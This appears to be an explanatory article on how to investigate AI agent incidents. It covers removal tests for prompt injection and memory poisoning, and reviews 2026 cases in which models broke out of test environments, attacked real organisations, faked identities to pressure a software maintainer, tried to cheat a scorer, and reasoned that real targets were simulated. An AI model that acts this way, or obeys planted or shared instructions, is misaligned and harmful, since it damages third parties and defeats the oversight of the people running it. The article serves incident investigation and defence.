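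Experiments give little reason to think that analysis of competing hypotheses makes people more accurate. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 people with knowledge of credibility assessment a summary of a child sexual abuse case. They told each participant that the defence, the accessory prosecution or the court had hired them, and told half to use the method. Participants assigned to the defence emphasised evidence against the witness more than those assigned to the prosecution did. The method did not significantly change credibility ratings or the choice of evidence.

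Results with working intelligence analysts are no better. Fifty British analysts judged which of four tribes a person in an invented case belonged to. The half who used the method were no more accurate than the rest, although they were much better at recognising which clues were informative.

Investigators of agents often have a stake in the answer too. An operator may prefer to find an attack, and a model's provider may prefer to find a badly configured agent. A table doesn't remove that stake, but it lets an outsider see which evidence the investigator considered and challenge individual cells. Tables can also mislead if investigators just count the evidence against each hypothesis. A vague hypothesis such as "the model behaved unpredictably" can then rank highest because no evidence could contradict it, which is a good reason to admit a hypothesis only if it comes with a prediction. Counting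 also ignores how common each cause is, which an investigator has to consider separately.

### When several causes are true at once

The investigator can test the combined hypothesis in case B by changing the request and the email independently, which gives four sets of runs. Suppose the clearer request is "Tidy the inbox by moving old mail to the archive" and the results are as follows.

| Runs with at least 100 deletions | Planted text present | Planted text removed |
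|---|---|---|
| "Tidy the inbox" | 34 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| "Tidy the inbox by moving old mail to the archive" | 3 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Clarifying the request while leaving the planted text in place prevents at least 31 of every 34 deletions, or 91%. Removing the planted text while keeping the vague request prevents at least 12 of 34, or 35%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some deletions needed both causes, so they are not portions of one total. On these figures, the firm would gain more from changing how people word their requests than from filtering email, although the email also played a part.

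The three groups of causes in Ezell and colleagues' framework can help an investigator look for joint causes. In case A, the developer's failure to screen incoming text is a system factor. The planted email and the agent's unneeded permission to send mail are contextual factors. If the agent mistook the paragraph for the bookkeeper's request, that is a cognitive error. The same incident can involve all of these. Ezell and colleagues accept that the line between system and contextual factors can be unclear, and advise placing a factor in whichever group best points to a fix.

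The email and the permission in case A each pass the but-for test. The agent forwarded invoices outside the firm in 1 of 40 runs without the email, and it could not have forwarded any without permission to send mail. The broad permission is therefore no reason to lower confidence that the email was a cause. That confidence should drop only if something else would have led the agent to forward the invoices without the email. A report could read: "The planted email caused the agent to forward the invoices. It could do so because the agent had permission to send mail, which the task did not require."

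Broad permissions are a but-for cause of many agent incidents, so naming them alone explains little about any one incident. They still belong in the report because the operator can change them. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. That case shows that injection is not the only reason to restrict agents.

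Some tools already report several causes. AgentAudit, by Nag and colleagues, can list secondary causes beside a primary one, but it gives a single confidence value for them all. Each cause needs its own grade, because the evidence for one may be stronger than for another. In case A, an investigator may be almost certain about the permission, which anyone can read from the settings, but less certain about the email if part of the agent's memory is missing. Reports also need to define "primary", because the cause that most raised the chance of harm may not be the easiest to repair.

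### Why an exact detail is worth more than a familiar action

A vague request, a faulty filter or a model update would not give the agent the stranger's address in case A, but almost any of the alternative causes could produce the deletions in case B.

How much a detail is worth depends on how often it would appear anyway:

weight of the detail = P(detail | the text supplied it) / P(detail | something else did).

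An agent would have almost no chance of producing a specific address of twenty or so arbitrary characters without the injection, provided that the address appeared nowhere else in its inputs. But if it was asked to tidy, there is a large chance that it would delete something even without an injection.

Many details fall between these extremes, and the investigator can use the runs without the planted text to see how unusual they are. Suppose the email in case B had set a 90-day limit, a round number that an agent might choose unprompted. If the agent applies that exact limit in 30 of 40 runs with the text and 2 of 40 without it, at least 28 of every 30 deletions with that limit, or 93%, depended on the text. The same figure for mass deletion of any kind would still be 35%. The investigator could report with some confidence that the email determined which messages the agent deleted, but with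 much less confidence that the agent would have deleted none without it.

The distinction matters to the mailbox owner because, if the agent would otherwise have chosen a one-year limit, the email caused the loss of nine months of messages.

An investigator should choose which detail to compare before looking at the runs, because any two texts about old mail will share something, and an investigator who checks enough features will eventually find a match that looks rare.

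### How often planted text works

Most planted text failed in published tests from 2026, but success rates varied widely. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a competition in which 3.2% of all attempts succeeded. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt published exploits, harm followed in about 1% of sessions. In *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark of 40 tasks, a language model judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as compromised, and a fixed rule counted 15.4%.

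Even on the highest of these figures, planted text failed in about four runs out of five, so proof that an agent read an injection does not prove that it obeyed one. But none of the averages is a good estimate for a particular incident. Success in *INFUSE* varied substantially from task to task, and the wording of the planted text and the model that read it can matter more than the average. In the competition, some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several families of models, while 95 successful attacks on the model Qwen worked on none of the closed models.

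Planted text can also do damage when the agent doesn't obey it. In *INFUSE*, GPT-4o-mini's judge-scored success at its proper tasks fell from 77.5% to 62.6% when injections were present. Some of that fall probably comes from runs in which the agent followed the attacker, but the text could also have distracted the agent into making an ordinary mistake. An investigator therefore can't rule out the planted text just because an error is unrelated to its instruction. The removal test covers this possibility because it counts any harm the text caused, whether or not the agent obeyed it.

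An attack success rate is also only half of what a causal finding needs. The other half is how often the action happens without the text. Suppose that general tests of an agent find mass deletion in 7% of runs with planted text of this kind and in 2% without it. The excess share is

(7 − 2) / 7 = 71%.

An investigator might conclude from that figure that the email in case B probably made the difference, but the same formula gave 35% when applied to the replay of case B. Both calculations can be correct, because the general tests average over very different tasks. The following invented breakdown would produce those rates.

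| Tasks in the general tests | Deletions without planted text | Deletions with planted text | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 requests to tidy an inbox | 110 (55%) | 170 (85%) | 35% |
| 9,800 other tasks | 90 (0.9%) | 530 (5.4%) | 83% |
| All 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 700 (7%) | 71% |

Most of the tasks give the agent no reason to delete anything, so when it does, the planted text is usually responsible. Case B belongs in the first row. The 71% figure does not apply to it, because that figure describes a deletion picked at random from all the tests.

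The finding should therefore be based on rates from the incident's own context, because the request, inbox, settings and model can all change how often the agent acts with or without the text. General rates are still useful when a replay is impossible or very small. The investigator should then use the closest available group, such as tidying requests on the same model, and say how it differs from the incident. In case B, using only tidying requests instead of all tasks would halve the estimate.

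In the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, injection accounted for 2 of 72 incidents with real-world harm. This low share is a reason to check for ordinary faults first when nobody has found any planted text. Once the logs show that the agent read an instruction to do what it then did, the case should be compared with those of other agents that read such instructions, and the 2-in-72 figure is of little use for that comparison.

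### Poisoned memory and the misbehaving model

Injected content can enter an agent's memory months before it does harm. By then the agent may treat it as the organisation's own policy, and an investigator may blame the model. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built such a case in *The Misattribution Gap*. Three agents produced reports together and shared a store of documents. An attacker uploaded one document that was written to look like a compliance policy and led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers in reports that should have left them out. The document contained no obvious command, and AprielGuard, a safety classifier trained to detect memory poisoning, flagged none of the 65 documents that met the test's criteria.

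Ahad and colleagues then applied three existing methods of failure attribution to 64 cases in which they knew that the document had caused the harm:

| How the method reads the record | Blamed memory | Blamed the model | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Repeatedly narrowing the search by half | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| One step at a time | 0 | 0 | 64 |

An organisation that accepted the second result would retrain its model and leave the document in place, so the agents would retrieve the document again for the next report.

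The result is a serious warning about reading logs, but it doesn't measure how well the methods tell the two causes apart. Every case had the same true answer, so a method that always gave memory as the cause would have scored 100%. The methods were also designed to find the faulty step in a run, which is a different task from choosing between memory and model. In 59 of the 65 valid cases on the main test model, the agent's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority, which would have given an investigator who read it an excellent lead.

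Ahad and colleagues argue formally that a misaligned model with clean memory could produce the same session logs as an aligned model with poisoned memory. Rerunning the session with clean memory distinguishes the two. Their test ranks the stored documents by how often the agents retrieve them, removes one at a time and repeats the task, then names the first document whose removal stops the violation. In 24 attack scenarios where the violation recurred, the test found the right document in 21 (87.5%). It raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but with so few scenarios the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

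In the three scenarios that the test missed, the model kept including patient identifiers after the document was removed. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in the shared store, where the agents save their output. Removing a poisoned document doesn't remove what the agents wrote under its influence. A fairer test would reset the store to its state before the upload, just as a replay of an email injection starts from a point before the agent reads the email.

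The definition of harm also affected the results. A text search found the forbidden identifier in 19% of outputs, while a language model acting as judge found it in 88%. Ahad and colleagues attribute the gap to outputs that conveyed the identifier's meaning without its exact wording. An investigator would want to see examples before accepting that such outputs leaked anything. The tests used small open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to stronger ones.

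The opposite mistake is to assume that an outsider planted a harmful memory entry. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that write harmful goals into their own memory, where later sessions adopt them. Because current models don't generally pursue such goals, the researchers prompted 11 frontier models to act as if they did. Under the weaker of two prompts, the goal spread to later sessions in 18% of runs. When the researchers removed the memory tool, the agents wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions, and it still spread in 11% of runs. An investigator therefore has to establish who wrote a harmful entry, and may miss the entry by checking only the official memory.

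An entry can also start out harmless. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely than its original purpose allowed. In case B, the user might once have told the agent to delete old newsletters. If the agent saved this as "the user wants old mail deleted", the entry could explain the mass deletion without an attacker or a malicious goal.

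The wording of the entry doesn't show which of these happened. The investigator needs the record of its creation, including the session, the account and the text the agent was reading at the time. A match between the entry and the action also doesn't prove that the entry influenced the action. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, compared what poisoned memories recommended with what agents later did, and treats the connection only as an association. To test whether the entry had an influence, the investigator has to remove the entry and rerun the agent, while leaving any planted email in place.

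### How a report keeps a rival open

Investigations often end with a rival explanation that nobody has disproved. Suppose that in case B a technician wiped the agent's memory before anyone copied it. The logs show the email, the request and the deletions, but an old memory entry about clearing mail could still have caused the deletions, and rerunning the agent without that memory can't rule this out.

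The report should name the rival explanation, say which missing evidence would confirm it or rule it out, and limit the confidence grade until that evidence is found. For case B, it could read: "The planted email possibly contributed to the deletions. The request to tidy the inbox is an equally good explanation. We also can't rule out a stored preference for deleting old mail, because the operator erased the agent's memory before copying it. A backup from before the incident would show whether the memory contained that preference. Until somebody finds a backup, we grade this finding no higher than 'possible'."

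The limit on confidence should depend on how well the remaining rival explanation accounts for the action. On the drug-safety scale, the finding can be at most "possible" if the rival explains the action as well as the planted text does, and at most "probable" if the rival is unlikely but not ruled out. In case A, a missing memory file might have contained the stranger's address. The file is a less likely source than the email, which is known to have contained the address, so "probable" is a reasonable limit if the other evidence is sound.

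A rival explanation caps confidence only in the claims it would undermine. In case B, the lost memory file makes it less certain why the agent deleted the messages, but doesn't affect the findings that it deleted them and had read the email. A cause that worked alongside the email, such as the unneeded permission in case A, sets no cap.

Investigators can avoid reaching any conclusion by keeping alternative explanations open. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the variability of models can give people plausible deniability, since anyone can say that the model does such things now and then. That claim is the null hypothesis, and investigators can test it by replaying the task without the injected content and counting how often the agent still takes the harmful action. If the agent forwards invoices outside the firm in 1 of 40 runs without the email in case A and 22 of 40 in case B, the claim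 is a weak explanation for case A but a strong one for case B. When a replay can't test an alternative explanation, the report can describe how investigators looked for evidence of it and what they found, for example that they checked every login for the week and found no unknown user.

Later events can also help distinguish between the surviving explanations, and Heuer's last step is to specify in advance which events would do so. In case B, the operator could watch how the agent handles the next few requests to tidy an inbox that contains no planted text. Mass deletions there would strengthen the case that the request was the cause. If the agent instead began deleting mail during tasks unrelated to tidying, the investigators would have to re-examine the memory, the settings and the model.

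## How published investigations graded and revised their causes

Removal tests are still rare in investigations of real incidents. The organisation that ran the agent usually explains the harm within days or weeks, using logs and the agent's stated reasoning. In 2026, however, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested their first explanations by experiment. Their incidents did not begin with text planted by an outsider, but the experimenters changed a few lines in an agent's context and counted what it did next, as an investigator of a suspected injection would.

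### Incidents blamed on planted text

In July 2025, someone slipped a malicious change into the public code of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. The change contained a prompt telling the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped it to customers in an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. Amazon said in its security bulletin that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running. By that account, the prompt reached customers' computers but never entered a model's context, and no harmful action followed, so there is no causal finding to grade.

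The Cline incident of February 2026 did affect users. Cline is another coding assistant, and an unknown person published an unauthorised version of it that installed the agent OpenClaw on the computers of developers who updated. Eight days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had described a way to reach Cline's publishing credentials. Cline used an AI agent to sort incoming issues on GitHub, and a planted instruction in an issue's title could make that agent run an outsider's code.

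Khan's work makes injection a strong explanation, and the rogue package shows that somebody had a working credential. But neither shows that the sorting agent read a planted title and then acted on it. Showing that requires the agent's log from the run in question. If a title gave the location of an outsider's code and the agent's next command fetched code from there, the match would be evidence as strong as the stranger's address in case A.

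The evidence shows that planted text was present in the Amazon Q case and points to a likely route in the Cline case, but in neither case does it include a measured effect on what an agent did. Detailed investigations of injections are scarce. In June 2026, AI Investigations was still asking for its first case file on an attack against an AI system.

### Anthropic's first explanation

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

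The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by an outside partner, Irregular, had left the internet open. The prompt also set no limits on where to look.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
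|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company with a name like the fictional target's and reached several hundred rows of live data | Real, and in two runs explicitly part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials leaked by a security company's scanner | Possibly real at first, then simulated |
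| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Simulated until late in the run, then real, at which point it stopped |

Anthropic had the transcripts, including the models' reasoning. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It argued that the models had been told they were offline and had, arguably reasonably, mistaken real systems for parts of a simulation. It also said that the line between the two kinds of failure was not sharp. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest model had stopped on its own, but warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

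This explanation combined two causal claims. The first was that the misconfiguration let the models reach real systems, which the network records could establish. The second was that the models attacked because they thought the systems were simulated, and the evidence for this was largely what the models had written.

### What the September experiments changed

On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the strong form of the second claim. It wrote that it should not have been so definite about what Claude believed when it had only Claude's own statements to go on. Since making the claim, it had restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, edited the evidence they saw, and counted how often they still acted.

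If Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought the internet was simulated, signs that the internet was real should have made it less likely to do so. Anthropic added such signs just before the model committed to uploading its package. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

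Anthropic also showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured carrying on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and had been reckless about possible harm.

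A weaker version of the simulation explanation still holds. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model may have been willing to continue as long as it could find any doubt that the environment was real.

The results for Opus 4.7 were different. That model had already described its target as real, so Anthropic tested whether permission mattered more.

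| Change to the transcript | Any action on the real company's system | Attempts to change data, scan the system or get past its login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note to the model forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

By the removal test, at least two thirds of the actions would not have happened if a banner like this one had been present. For Opus 4.7, the experiment therefore supports part of Anthropic's July explanation, in which it suggested that clear limits in the prompt would probably have prevented the incidents. For Mythos 5, the experiments undermined the claim about belief. An investigator who assigns a single cause to several incidents can miss this kind of difference.

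The September work also weakened the most reassuring detail in the July report, that the internal research model had recognised a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, though it might have stopped later in some of the others. Even so, the original run did not show that the model would usually stop. Replacing the company's name with an invented one, or making other details look fake, reduced the rate to zero, so evidence that the target was real did make the model more likely to stop.

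Anthropic still considers the misconfiguration a cause and believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the partner's environment had been isolated as intended. But the September assessment rejected the misconfiguration as a nearly complete explanation, which gave the company reason to examine how it trains its models as well as the network settings.

Anthropic also ran an experiment directly relevant to planted text, in which it inserted a reminder of the permitted scope at different distances from a harmful action by Mythos 5.

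| Position of the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The same sentence had less than half the effect when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. An investigator testing a planted email therefore has to put it where the agent originally read it, because moving it next to the harmful action could greatly exaggerate its influence.

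Anthropic described several limits of these experiments. The restarted runs kept the model's earlier steps, so some of the misbehaviour may have continued what was already in the transcript. A Claude model also invented the tool results in the longer continuations, and language models graded the outcomes. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because a grader's errors probably affect both conditions alike.

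Anthropic could not find a root cause in training. Milder biased reasoning appeared during training but did not become more common over time. Adding training environments aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain why newer models show less of it. Anthropic has tested which changes to the context altered the models' actions, but it has only a hypothesis about why Mythos 5 reasons this way.

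The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but another misconfiguration stopped its command to end the task from working. It then broke into a third party's machine, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of this incident. In a related experiment, Anthropic gave the internal research model a working way to end its task, and the model always used it within four turns of losing its target. This suggests that being unable to end the task contributed to the fourth incident, but the experiment involved a different model in a different run, so this is a probable cause at most.

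### The prompts that did not fully explain AISI's incident

AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

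AISI named several contributing causes: the agents' persistence, a very hard task, open internet access, weak monitoring and the lack of any instruction against deceiving people. Some prompts were also misconfigured, which led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope. But AISI wrote that "this does not fully explain the behaviours", because the agent acted the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

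This comparison resembles an accidental removal test. The runs with correct prompts show that the faulty prompt was not necessary for the behaviour in general. They don't show how much the faulty prompt contributed, since that would require the rate of unsanctioned actions under each kind of prompt. The faulty prompt could also still have been a but-for cause in a particular run that had one.

In August, AISI would not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and called its analysis so far "a mixed picture". The agent's reasoning supports that caution. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the agent first ruled out one method because it would cause real harm. It later wrote that it was on the real GitHub and that the consequences were genuine, but carried on.

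AISI also found something close to an injection passing between agents. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The later agents very probably learned what to use from the messages, because reusing those particular accounts is a distinctive detail. But AISI did not report a replay with the messages removed, so the reported evidence doesn't establish whether those agents would have left the permitted scope without them.

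On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a second investigation, focused on the attack against the software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary that Mythos 5 would have worked from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 statements suggesting or saying that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the situation.

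After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 30%). The section therefore greatly reduced attacks but did not reliably prevent them.

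Anthropic had found that one blunt line about the real internet was enough to stop the original upload in its own incident. The two results may differ because the incidents were different or because the text was in a different position. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, while Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary of earlier work.

Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at the arguments that Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, from which the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file doesn't show whether the maintainer is a human or an AI. All the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured a simulated maintainer. They concluded that Mythos 5 "likely" engages in motivated reasoning,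 which is a firmer finding than AISI's in August. They tentatively attributed the pattern to training that favours finishing tasks, and described their evidence for this as relatively indirect.

### Why the replication rates differ

Both organisations tested whether the behaviour would recur. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag tasks, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The other published rates for Mythos 5 range from about 20% to more than 80%.

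| Set-up | What counted | Mythos 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's original runs | Any unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 runs (21%) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Anthropic's simulated tasks | At least one severely harmful action | 82% | Opus 5: 31%; Mythos 5.1: 33% |
| AISI's 100 simulated scenarios | Attempted delivery of malicious code to an outsider | 60% | GPT-6 Astra: 32%; Opus 5: 1%; Mythos 5.1: 0.3% |
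| Anthropic's replay of the GitHub attack from one point | Starting the attack | 83% | Three other models: 0–13% |

The figure of nine runs comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The replay rates come from the same assessment, as reported by Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

These rates measure different things. The replay began from a point in a run that had already led to an attack, so 83% is the chance of attacking given that history. The 21% covers whole runs from the start, most of which never reached such a point. Anthropic's simulated tasks used an automated auditor that tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Definitions of harm also differ, which may partly explain why Opus 5 scores 31% in one simulation and 1% in the other.

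Mythos 5 had the highest rate in every set-up, so the finding that it is unusually prone to this behaviour is fairly secure. The finding that newer Claude models are safer is less secure, because Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models had improved or had become better at recognising a test. The newer models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

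### One break-in and several motives

Investigators quickly established who attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, but the reason for the attack stayed in dispute for longer. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026 without knowing which model was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. According to Raftari, who worked from OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

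The evidence is unusually broad. OpenAI had its agents' transcripts, Hugging Face had forensic records from its own systems, and the evaluation organisation METR carried out an outside investigation. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

All three organisations linked the attack to a hacking test the agents were taking, but Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the three described the agents' motive differently. Hugging Face inferred that the agents expected to find the test's reference solutions on its servers and wanted to cheat. METR found that agents most often joined the attack out of curiosity about the program that scored the test, hoping to trick it. OpenAI reported that most agents already had the right answers but expressed a mistaken belief in their reasoning that the scorer also required a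 particular method.

Lemieux and Abouzeid give the explanation medium confidence and mark it as contested. More evidence might not produce a single answer, because the 700 agents may have had different reasons. The explanations also overlap, since an agent that wanted to understand the scorer might well have looked for the reference solutions.

The message board also contained text that may have worked like an injection. One agent hesitated, then went ahead after another posted that authorisation had arrived. This order of events supports an association between the message and the action. But other agents read about the attack there, called it unethical and refused, so exposure to the board was not enough to make every agent join. Measuring the message's effect would require a removal test.

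Even the transcripts in this case need checking, because METR found agents testing faked tool calls in about 7% of them, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. An investigator who relied on such a transcript could record an action that never took place. Hugging Face's own records are therefore especially valuable, because they show what happened on its side.

### Explanations that nobody has tested

OpenClaw's deletion of Summer Yue's emails in February 2026 is among the best-known agent incidents. It is usually attributed to an instruction lost in compaction, but AI Investigations points out that this explanation is the operator's own reconstruction, that nobody else has examined it, and that nobody has published an investigation. A lost instruction could explain why the agent began deleting emails, but not why it ignored later commands to stop. On the drug-safety scale, compaction is a "possible"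 cause.

Google's case has slightly more evidence. Its Gemini model entered the systems of three real organisations during tests by Irregular in May 2026, guessing a password in one case and using publicly exposed credentials in the other two. Google said that Gemini took the websites to be within the test's scope and that the model stopped in all three cases. Raftari treats the detailed cause as provisional because Google had published no technical report. Google's explanation also has the same form as the one that Anthropic gave in July and partly withdrew in September. Google may be right, but a claim about what a model believed needs the kind of test that Anthropic later ran.

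Lemieux and Abouzeid give low confidence both to the claim that the agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer in a blog post acted autonomously and to the explanation of why it did so. They note that an anonymous operator came forward afterwards. Identifying an operator can add a rival explanation, because the person who runs an agent may have told it what to write.

### Thirteen high ratings for who, one for why

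Lemieux and Abouzeid's separate ratings for who acted and why show how common this gap is. Their table groups 18 incidents into 16 rows.

| Confidence | An autonomous agent acted | The stated reason is correct |
|---|---|---|
| High | 13 | 1 |
| High for some incidents in the row, medium for others | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 7 |
| Low | 1 | 8 |

The one high rating for a reason belongs to the pricing experiments, where researchers could set up the market themselves and vary the conditions.

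The ratings also differ by who investigated. In 11 of the 16 rows, the only published investigation came from a developer. Confidence in the reason is high in none of those rows, medium in four and low in seven. The other five rows draw on a government body, outside investigators, academic researchers or a victim, and confidence is high in one, medium in three and low in one. The numbers are small, many of the incidents are related, and the strict conditions for a "high" rating partly produce this pattern.

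A controlled comparison did not guarantee the top rating. Lemieux and Abouzeid rated Anthropic's explanation "medium (revised)" after the September experiments. This seems about right, because a single rating has to cover two claims. The experiments give strong evidence that a clear prohibition would have stopped Opus 4.7, but much weaker evidence about why Mythos 5 discounted signs of a real target. AISI's incident was also rated medium, before the October experiments. Those experiments would justify more confidence that Mythos 5 did not simply lack information about the maintainer, but no more confidence in any account of how its training produced the behaviour.

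The sample leaves out human-directed misuse, so these ratings provide little direct evidence about injection. Injection may be easier to confirm than most of the causes in the table, because an investigator can remove a planted email and rerun the incident, which nobody can do with a model's biased reasoning.

### A record written mostly by developers

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the models' developers, and this affects which incidents become public. OpenAI warned against using its reports to judge how often misalignment occurs, and its monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. Google did not announce the Gemini incidents at first because it judged that the companies had suffered no damage. In Lemieux and Abouzeid's sample, only AISI's report gives the number of runs in which such behaviour could have occurred,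 which readers need to calculate a rate.

Searches done in good faith can also miss cases. Anthropic's first review overlooked a set of transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident only while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else of similar severity. Raftari concludes that finding no cases is weak evidence that none exist unless the organisation can show that its records were complete and its search sensitive enough.

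Outsiders can sometimes find evidence that a developer doesn't control. The research laboratory Transluce used public records of web scans to trace agents that had probed data providers for weaknesses. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, this moved the earliest known activity of that kind from May 2026 back to March. Transluce said its evidence was consistent with agents having learned the behaviour across training runs, but did not prove it. The public records could show when and where the agents acted, but not what was in their contexts.

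Outside reviewers need the developer's cooperation, and the terms vary. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. For its own incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and employees for at least eight weeks. The terms were narrower for an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked only from the report and that Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers can weigh a review properly only if the reviewers disclose such terms.

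Agreement between two organisations is also weaker evidence when they have worked together. AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the GitHub attack on the same day, but they had studied the same transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked. Agreement between their experiments is stronger evidence than agreement between their readings of the transcripts, because the experiments could have contradicted the interpretation they shared.

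A developer's interests can help a reader decide which of its claims need the most checking. Anthropic first gave a mainly operational explanation, then revised it to fault its own model. The revision is more credible because it is less favorable to a company that sells models. Anthropic's finding that newer models behave better needs more checking, because it suits the company and is the finding that a model's awareness of being tested could most easily distort.

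When injected content is the suspected cause, the larger problem may be that the organisation holding the evidence is less able to investigate and report it. The best-documented incidents of 2026 occurred in tests run by organisations with complete transcripts, research staff and access to the exact model. An injection is more likely to reach an ordinary firm that rents its model, keeps partial logs and is not used to publishing what went wrong.
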